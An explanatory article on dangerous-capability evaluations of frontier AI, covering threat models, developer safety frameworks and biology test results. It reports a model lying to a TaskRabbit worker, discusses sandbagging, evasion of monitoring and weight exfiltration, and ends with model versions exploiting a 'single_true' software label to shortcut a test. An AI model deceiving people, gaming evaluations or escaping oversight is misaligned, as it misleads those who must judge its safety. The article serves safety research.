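# Extreme risks from frontier AI models and the tests for dangerous capabilities

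## Extreme risks and the tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has an ability that could contribute substantially to very large harm, such as the ability to break into computer systems or to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their most capable models, sometimes with outside organisations, and use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards limit the harm a model can do: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering and monitoring its use, restricting access, and protecting its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) from theft.

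Developers need to test for dangerous capabilities because training a general-purpose model on very large amounts of data produces skills that nobody set out to create, and developers may discover some of them only after the model exists. This kind of testing took shape in 2022 and 2023. A California law enacted in September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

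### Frontier models and extreme risks

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by twenty-one authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper defines a "frontier" model as one that is close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. This definition is loose, as the paper acknowledges, because someone has to decide which tests go into the average and how much each counts. In common use, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far.

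There are three reasons to focus on frontier models. Causing harm on a huge scale is difficult, and even well-funded terrorist groups usually fail at it, so a weak model would be little help. A model that can do more kinds of tasks also creates more ways to cause harm, and researchers understand new models less well than old ones.

Lawmakers have preferred a definition that a developer can check before training begins. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Computing power is easy to count but a poor proxy for ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 below this threshold, including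 some that advanced the frontier. To allow for such changes, the act requires a state department to reassess the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme" to mean damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. They also included social and political disruption on a comparable scale, such as the outbreak of a war between states, which is much harder to quantify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy for severe risks, also uses hundreds of billions of dollars but starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured. The California act starts far lower, at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, uses a similar scale to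 the act, so OpenAI now works with two definitions. An accident that killed sixty people would be a catastrophe under the act but would fall hundreds of times short of the scale Shevlane and colleagues set in 2023. Claims about "catastrophic" AI risk are therefore hard to compare without knowing which scale each one uses.

Shevlane and colleagues left out two large classes of harm. One is structural risk, which depends mostly on how AI interacts with economies and political systems, and testing a single model can reveal little about it. The other is harm from a model doing an important job badly, which ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability already address.

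### Capability and propensity

A model that is able to do something harmful will not necessarily do it. Shevlane and colleagues use "capability" for what a model is able to do and "propensity" for its tendency to use that ability harmfully. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure capability, while alignment evaluations measure propensity.

The distinction matters because harm can arise in two ways. A person can misuse a model to cause harm, or a misaligned model can itself take a harmful course that neither its developer nor its user intended. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between malicious use and malfunctions, and counts loss of human control as a malfunction. California's statute likewise covers both expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and a model that evades its developer's control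 or, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

A model can cause extreme harm through misuse or misalignment only if it has the ability to do so. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This rule of thumb does not take into account how likely the harm is, so a model classed as highly dangerous may never hurt anyone. The developer may still release such a model, but needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behaviour. That assurance is difficult to provide because a model may behave well in every setting the testers tried and differently when it has a real opportunity to do harm. An ability is easier to establish because one clear success shows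 that it exists, though failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it is absent.

The routes overlap. Skill at finding software flaws would help both a criminal and a model trying to escape the system its developer runs it on. One hacking test can therefore help assess both risks, even though the safeguards against a malicious customer differ from those against the model.

### The first outside tests, 2022 and 2023

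Several of the field's terms come from early tests of a model that is now long out of date. In August 2022 OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside specialists, eventually more than 50, to probe it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, describes what they found.

Some of the testers focused on weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. This was an early, informal measurement of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other resources available to them. The testers also found that many of GPT-4's answers were wrong or too vague to use, especially when they asked for long, multi-step instructions.

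In the best-known test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, examined whether GPT-4 could survive and spread on its own. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. It then examined whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. ARC judged the versions it tried ineffective at the task.

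In a famous episode from these trials, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that ARC's fuller account describes heavy human support throughout, although the story is often told as if the model came up with the plan unaided. The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie to fit a conversation, but poor evidence that it could carry out a scheme.

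ARC's negative result had its own weakness. The test lacked elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. ARC could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further for the task, and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need both before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

ARC's evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues continued the work under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". The paper by Shevlane and colleagues, published in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, turned a handful of separate exercises into a general programme. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 setting out how they would manage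 such risks.

### From a threat to a decision

Developers need several steps of reasoning to judge from a test score whether a model is safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes these steps from the industry's perspective. A hypothetical example from biology shows how they fit together.

Testing for dangerous capabilities begins with a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. For example, the threat might be a person with basic training in biology and almost no laboratory experience who wants to produce a known disease agent. This person would need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

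Specialists then ask where that person would most likely get stuck, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck. They might decide it is the practical skill, because laboratory procedures fail for reasons that manuals leave out, and a beginner often cannot tell what went wrong. If a model cannot help with those failures, its knowledge of textbook biology matters much less.

The next test should cover the hard step without endangering anyone. The testers might describe failed experiments with a harmless bacterium and ask the model to find the mistake in each. They give the same problems to experienced biologists and to beginners with a search engine, because the model's score means little without a human baseline. If the model does no better than the beginners, then on this evidence it adds nothing to what they can already do. A beginner might be able to consult a model that matches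 the biologists somewhat as they would a specialist.

Before seeing any results, the developer sets an indicative threshold, a score on this one test that will count as a warning. In the example, it could be the biologists' typical score. Setting the score beforehand makes it harder to explain away an awkward result later. The warning concerns a capability threshold, a level of ability described in words at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or restrictions. For instance, a model reaches one of OpenAI's capability thresholds if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

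If the model passes the mark, the developer still has to judge whether it has reached the capability threshold, because diagnosing a failed experiment from a written description is easier than fixing one in the lab. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgement, which also draws on expert probing and more expensive outside evaluations. The company treats a model's test results as a lower bound on its capabilities, because better prompting or tools may improve its performance later. It also holds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but that a high score on them does not establish that it has.

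Some cases are harder to judge because testing neither confirms nor rules out a dangerous capability. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not show that the model was below it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing failed to rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. In the hypothetical case, the developer might block dangerous biology requests, open the full model only to vetted laboratories and tighten security around the weights. If the remaining risk were still too high, it would not release the model.

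The first step, in which specialists choose the bottleneck to test, is probably the weakest. If they choose the wrong one, even an excellent test will measure the wrong thing, and outsiders can rarely tell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that OpenAI consults external experts while drafting its threat models, but an internal advisory group approves them. This consultation is useful, but it falls well short of independent review.

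For a model well behind the frontier, developers can instead check whether it consistently scores below an earlier model they have already judged safe, which is quick and cheap. They can also simulate a large part of the threat from end to end, for example by having beginners carry out a harmless imitation of the main steps with and without the model. A simulation doesn't depend on guessing the bottleneck correctly, but it costs far more. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the comparison and moving towards simulation as the easier methods stop giving reassurance, though it acknowledges that real assessments are rarely so orderly.

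### What Shevlane and colleagues asked of the tests

No single test can do all this, so Shevlane and colleagues list qualities that a collection of tests should have, one of which is a wide range of difficulty. If every question is extremely hard, each new model scores near zero until one suddenly does well, and the developer gets no warning. Easier and intermediate questions let the developer see models improving before then, and questions too hard for present models keep the test useful for later ones.

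They also wanted adversarial testing, in which researchers search for alarming behaviour rather than sample a model's typical behaviour. This includes looking for abilities nobody has noticed. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Any test run before that discovery would have underestimated its abilities.

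Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product may measure its refusals rather than its abilities. For roughly this reason, OpenAI reported many GPT-4 results from an early version with few mitigations, and developers now often test a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusal training. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations on smaller models before a big training run, at intervals during the run, and again after release, when users find new applications and the developer ships updates. They said bad enough results should delay or pause training. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), likewise treats evaluations as integral to a model's entire lifecycle.

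A system's risk also depends on the tools and filters added to the model. One of OpenAI's outside testers linked GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and a purchasing tool. Starting from a leukaemia drug as a harmless stand-in, the system found alternative compounds that were for sale. A test of GPT-4 alone would have missed this. A filter on the model's answers, by contrast, can make the whole system safer than the model alone, so Shevlane and colleagues wanted results both with and without such additions.

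The tests must be safe to run. In ARC's trial, the model deceived a real TaskRabbit worker, and a careless test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet could let it do so.

The hardest request to meet is that the collection address as many plausible threat models as possible. A developer can widen the range of difficulty by writing more questions, but it can test only for threats that someone has already thought of. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable model might find ways to cause harm that no analyst anticipated.

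## Threat analysis and the list of dangerous capabilities

Before writing tests, developers and outside specialists have to decide which dangers are worth testing for. They do this by threat modelling, a practice that comes from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the large developers do it.

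Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that leads to a financial crash, and ask how a model could help cause it, or start with what models can do and ask how someone might misuse it. They survey experts, study the history of similar technologies, forecast when models will gain particular skills and run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an unfolding attack. The aim is to make threats specific enough to test. For example, "AI and chemical weapons" is too vague, so analysts might narrow it to a moderately skilled group seeking help with a known chemical weapon, which gives testers an actor and a task.

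Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its thresholds directly on threat analysis. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in each way.

### The nine capabilities of 2023

Shevlane and colleagues drew up an early list of nine dangerous capabilities, which they said was not exhaustive.

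| Capability | What a model might be able to do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, avoid detection inside a network, or plant subtle bugs in code it writes for others |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, predict their effect, keep track of what to conceal, and pass as a person |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and talk them into things they would not otherwise do |
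| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence where many actors are involved |
| Weapons acquisition | Help someone obtain or build weapons, or make discoveries that lead to new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out long plans with many dependent steps, and adapt when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks, or speed up the people who do |
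| Situational awareness | Recognise that it is a model, and tell whether it is in training, under test or in use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its developer's systems, earn money, obtain computing power and run other AI systems |

The capabilities on the list differ in how directly they lead to harm. Weapons acquisition is close to a harm in itself, while long-horizon planning is a skill any business would want in an assistant. Situational awareness does no direct harm, but it would help a misaligned model behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, although these could contribute to the same harms.

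Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous situations to involve several capabilities at once. For instance, a model trying to spread on its own would need hacking skill to get out, planning to keep going, some way to earn money and probably deception to avoid notice. Separate test scores can therefore mislead. Several moderate abilities might be more dangerous together than one strong one. A model that lacks an ability may also still be dangerous, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system may be able to supply it, as when GPT-4 turned to a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA. Shevlane and colleagues left it to later research to determine which combinations are worst.

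### How OpenAI narrowed the list

In April 2025 OpenAI set out five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track most closely, drawing partly on a framework from Meta. The risk has to be:

- Plausible: analysts can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
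- Net new: the same people could not cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Three "tracked categories" met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including work on the model itself). OpenAI measures these capabilities for each major release and prepares safeguards in advance.

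It placed five other areas in "research categories": long-range autonomy (carrying out a long operation, such as a cyber attack, without human direction), sandbagging (performing worse in tests than in real use), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Each is there either because its threat models and tests need more work or because the ability is dangerous mainly because it could weaken safeguards.

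Most of the nine capabilities from 2023 still appear in this scheme in some form. For example, long-horizon planning became part of long-range autonomy, and deception is relevant to both sandbagging and undermining safeguards. Political strategy has no obvious successor, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. Combinations of capabilities also still matter. If a model has both long-range autonomy and a high level of ability in a tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

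The Frontier Model Forum lists similar criteria for the risks that belong in such policies: the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the harm is severe, the path to it is credible, and the damage is sudden or irreversible. The Forum doesn't require the risk to be measurable, which is the most debatable of OpenAI's criteria. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a research category partly because the necessary information is classified, so the company cannot study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. These barriers are a better reason to worry less, because secrecy makes a risk harder to test but doesn't reduce it.

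### The lists in late 2026

Developers have revised their lists in different directions. According to AGORA, a database of AI policies, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. Anthropic still listed cyber operations in 2025, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omits them.

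METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies, identifies biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research as the most common threats. Some companies have quite different priorities. Cohere's framework, for example, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but not the sudden mass-casualty events that the other policies address.

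The table compares four developers with the European Union's Code of Practice. The dates are those of the documents, except in Meta's column, which follows METR's comparison.

| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Meta, from METR, December 2025 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
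| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Tracked | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Yes | Yes | No | No separate category |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Research categories | Yes | Yes, at a lower "tracked" level | No | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Handled elsewhere | No | Yes, exploratory | No | Yes |

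A "yes" can mean different things for different companies. Meta counts widespread damage from scams and fraud as a cyber risk, while OpenAI's cyber category covers breaking into well-defended systems. A "no" means only that the policy doesn't treat the risk as a separate category, and the company may address it in another way.

### Persuasion and the spread of information

"Information dissemination" can refer to two different dangers. A model might produce propaganda, fake news or personally tailored messages for millions of people, and the harm would come from what they came to believe. It might also teach one person how to make a weapon, where the danger comes from giving that person correct information.

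Developers usually classify dangerous technical knowledge under weapons or cyber attacks, and test how much it helps someone do a task. Mass persuasion needs its own category and its own experiments, which measure changes in belief or behaviour. It is also harder to filter, because an essay on tax policy reads the same whether a student or a covert influence operation asked for it, while a request for help with a weapon may reveal the user's intent.

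OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the category did not fit the framework's focus on severe harm. The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will deal with persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. Persuasion would also not easily meet the requirement for immediate or irremediable harm, because opinions tend to shift gradually and opponents have time to respond.

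Google DeepMind agrees with much of this. It expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, but it sees these as reasons to avoid very burdensome security measures, not to leave manipulation out. It is concerned about models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. The company calls this category exploratory. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative said the company had developed a new set of evaluations for it, including some with human participants.

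European law defines the "systemic" risks of AI models broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so manipulation can qualify even if no one dies. Shevlane and colleagues also counted a significant decline in the quality of public debate as a possible extreme harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as extreme. Better experiments on persuasion would help, but even a very persuasive model might cause harm too slowly to meet OpenAI's criteria.

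### Why Anthropic's core threats leave out cyber attacks

Anthropic's policy lists four core threats: people with basic technical training making known chemical or biological weapons, well-resourced teams making new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes how the company's August 2026 risk report combines the two weapons threats. Neither the policy nor the report has a separate category for cyber attacks.

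Anthropic prefers to study a few threats closely, according to its *Risk Report* (February 2026). It looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI clearly adds to the danger. It also favours threats that would be hard to spot early and respond to. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.

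These criteria are general, but they suggest a case for leaving out cyber attacks. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Cyber attacks have been very expensive, but victims have usually been able to rebuild their systems. No cyber attack has had consequences close to those of COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as a benchmark for new biological weapons.

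The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. The risk from combined capabilities strengthens his objection. OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get past its developer's containment and monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

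Anthropic does cover part of this danger. In its analysis of sabotage, it considers whether a model might plant flaws in code or copy its own weights out of the company's systems. It also looks for customers who misuse its models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists cyber operations among seven areas of harm in which the company disrupted malicious activity. But catching past misuse is different from deciding in advance how much hacking ability would make a new model too dangerous to release.

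That difference could affect a release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic can also choose to hold a model back, but its policy has no cyber threshold that would prompt it to. Leaving out cyber attacks is consistent with Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, but the objection still seems right because hacking can worsen several of the threats on Anthropic's list.

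### Finding the step where a model would help most

Once analysts have chosen a threat, they break it into stages. Cybersecurity specialists call the stages of an attack a "kill chain". In broad terms, an attacker chooses and studies a target, breaks in, moves through the network towards something valuable while avoiding detection, and then steals or damages it.

The hardest stage of a cyberattack depends on the attacker. Someone with no technical training may never get into a network. A criminal group that buys access from other criminals may instead have too few skilled people to work through many networks at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore advises developers to state their assumptions about an attacker's skills, tools and resources. Developers can then concentrate their safeguards on the steps where a model's help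 would matter most.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched attackers' actual use of AI to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of the methods cyber attackers use. The results challenged the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of methods shows how dangerous they are. One plausible reason is that a model can supply skills the attacker lacks.

OpenAI divides the making and use of a biological weapon into five broad stages: ideation (choosing an agent), acquisition (obtaining it), magnification (producing more of it), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. OpenAI tests whether a model can provide sensitive information at each stage, including help when laboratory work goes wrong. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for example to order materials online.

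People with different training get stuck at different steps. Someone with an undergraduate science degree may need help with much of the process. Anthropic's analysis of new weapons instead concerns a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and members who have recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team lacks a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, so the question is whether a model could take that person's place. The same model might help the graduate a great deal but add almost nothing for the team.

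Helping with the hardest stage of an attack can raise the chance of success more than helping with all the others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group has an 80% chance of completing each of four stages and a 5% chance of completing the fifth. If the stages are independent, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 2%. A model that made the four easier stages certain would raise this to 5%, while one that raised only the hardest stage to 50% would raise it to about 20%. Real attacks are more complicated, since one missing skill can cause failure at several stages and an attacker may find a way around a difficult one.

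### What threat analysis can miss

A credible path to disaster may still be very unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have limited evidence for judging these paths. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risks from past failure rates, but most estimates for frontier AI are qualitative, and the numerical ones often rest on expert opinion.

Unforeseen paths to harm also weaken the conclusion that a model is safe. Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of its capability levels, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. But the model could still help someone cause harm through abilities that the levels don't cover. The company continues to look for further areas of risk.

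The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill and generally leave out well-resourced expert groups, which may be able to do the most damage. It is also unclear how to count small amounts of help to many beginners, whose combined attacks could overwhelm the people defending computer systems even if no single attack were extreme.

The Forum suggests looking for unforeseen risks by studying how people use models after release and by consulting experts from fields outside the current list. However, developers cannot monitor how people use an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own computer. Even where monitoring is possible, it may reveal a new kind of misuse only after someone has tried it. Early attempts at cyber attacks may be small enough to learn from, but the first successful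 use of a new biological weapon could be catastrophic.

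## Written and computational tests in biology

OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns novices who want to create a known threat. The company hypothesizes that they get stuck mainly in the wet lab, where scientists work with liquids, cells and living organisms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the main difficulties there as troubleshooting failed experiments and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people rarely write down. A search engine is little help with troubleshooting or with tacit knowledge such as what a healthy cell culture looks like under a microscope.

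Some widely used tests measure something easier than practical know-how. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight developers tested for biological risk. One common set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded them of a science quiz. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was much more informative because it targets practical know-how. VCT comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that researches catastrophic biological risks, and is one of four tests that OpenAI uses for its High level.

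### The four tests for OpenAI's High level

VCT has 322 questions, which specialist virologists wrote and reviewed. Each describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements about it. To get a question right, the model must select every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 combinations of true and false and ten allow 1,024. Scores under this rule also understate what experts know. Someone with a 75% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a five-statement question right only about 24% of the time.

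SecureBio gave the questions to 36 virologists, who answered within their own specialties and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. The 78th percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

The research organisation FutureHouse made ProtocolQA by putting serious mistakes into common published protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments). Each question describes the result of following the faulty instructions and asks how to fix them. OpenAI turned 108 of these multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, and used the results of 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience as its human baseline. Ho and Berg doubt that artificial mistakes resemble real ones. They also point out that someone planning an attack could look up the correct protocol.

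Answers to TroubleshootingBench questions are much harder to look up. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols they had used themselves, and to change several steps substantially if the protocol came from a publication. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing subtle or realistic errors in how it was carried out. Independent experts reviewed the questions, and the final set has 156 questions on 52 protocols that are not available online. Twelve other experts provided the human baseline.

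The fourth test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI wrote them with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published them. They cover all five of OpenAI's stages of making and using a biological weapon. Some require knowledge that only people who have tried a procedure would have. To answer others, an outsider would have to track down the people who wrote the relevant papers. The threshold is a consensus score of 80%, based on the experts' most common answer to each question.

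| Test | Questions | Human baseline | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 322, select all true statements | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answer | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | Expert consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
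| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are set at about the 80th percentile, a score that only one expert in five beats. An average would be easier to beat because it includes the experts who did badly, while the top score would depend on a single person. The 80th percentile is closer to what a beginner could expect from a good specialist, which is the kind of help that worries OpenAI. But only two or three of the twelve scientists who took TroubleshootingBench could have scored above the threshold, so a different twelve might have produced a noticeably different threshold.

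Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct. It failed ProtocolQA, which is odd because that test uses the best-known procedures. The short-answer format may be part of the reason, since it gives no options to choose from. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that models had largely saturated the multiple-choice collection from which ProtocolQA comes.

As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and says further laboratory studies with people could change that conclusion. It also suspects that models have saturated, or nearly saturated, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, and is considering retiring both. Without those two tests, Astra's results would be one pass and one fail. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still used TroubleshootingBench eight weeks later.

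### How refusals change a score

Because of its safety training, Astra refused many questions on the tacit-knowledge test. Its percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals, where a "refusal" includes a cautious reply that doesn't fully answer the question. There are three ways to turn these into a score:

- Counting refusals as wrong gives 38 out of 60, or 63.3%.
- Counting refusals as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90%.
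- Leaving refusals out gives 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

Astra's score falls below the 80% threshold by the first method but reaches it by the other two. OpenAI reports the first score but compares the second with the threshold. The second score is an upper bound because it assumes that Astra knew the answer to every question it refused. SecureBio leaves refusals out, which assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest.

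To reach 80%, Astra would have needed to answer correctly 10 of the 16 questions it refused. It seems likely that it would have done so if those questions were no harder than the others, but models refuse questions that look dangerous, and these may also be the most specialised. If Astra had guessed at random among the four options on each refused question, it would have got about four more right and scored 70%.

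OpenAI's method is sensible for a safety decision because a refusal can never hide an ability. But refusing more raises the score, and a model that refused everything would get 100%. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to the model's safety training, not to greater ability in biology.

SecureBio's method works poorly when a model answers few questions. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused more than 90% of a SecureBio test on dangerous human pathogens. It outscored GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that answered almost the whole test, but Claude's score covered only the few questions it answered, so the two results are not directly comparable. Refusals can also be hard to recognise. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied much of the answer.

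Refusal rates also change after release, as developers adjust their filters. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 57% a week later. A published score that depends on refusals may therefore be out of date within days.

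Astra is far above the threshold on VCT with every method, so the choice of method does not change the conclusion. Where the choice does matter, developers can avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only model, as OpenAI does for its next level.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI thinks the obstacles include having creative ideas and designing new pathogens. Testing pathogen design directly would be dangerous, so the company uses related prediction tasks whose answers come from laboratory measurements.

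| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Best Astra result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells of a type used in gene therapy package | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How single changes to a human protein affect its function | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The outcome of a coronavirus cell-entry experiment | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear as a bacterial virus and its host evolve | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

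A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the results in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the real one. R² is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. Negative log-likelihood penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that then happened.

Astra missed all four thresholds, and on two of the tests it barely differed from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals don't explain the low scores. On the human protein, the helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, 0.35 against 0.40.

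Three of the four tests are new and use unpublished experimental results, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Memorisation was harder to rule out for the human protein, which researchers have studied for years. OpenAI therefore gave the models the measurements for about half of the 411 mutations and kept the well-studied ones out of the half they had to predict. Another advantage of laboratory data over expert-written questions is that it can show a model is wrong even when no human could have given a better answer. But because the data is secret, outsiders cannot check the tests and have to trust OpenAI's account of them.

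The tasks only approximate the threat, by design. The coronavirus experiment used stand-ins that could not reproduce, and the evolution experiment used viruses that infect only bacteria. OpenAI argues that failing to predict the effect of single mutations may indicate limited ability to design something new, since prediction is the narrower problem and design the harder one. That is reasonable, but a high score would be difficult to interpret. The thresholds are provisional, and those for the three new tests draw on a survey of 14 outside experts.

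### Two tests that OpenAI retired

In the same system card, OpenAI published final results from two older design tests and explained why it was dropping them. In one, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to say which would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but OpenAI left this out of the instructions so that the model would have to consider every combination, which would require real biochemical knowledge. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of its model had worked out the number from a technical label in the test's software that contained "single_true".

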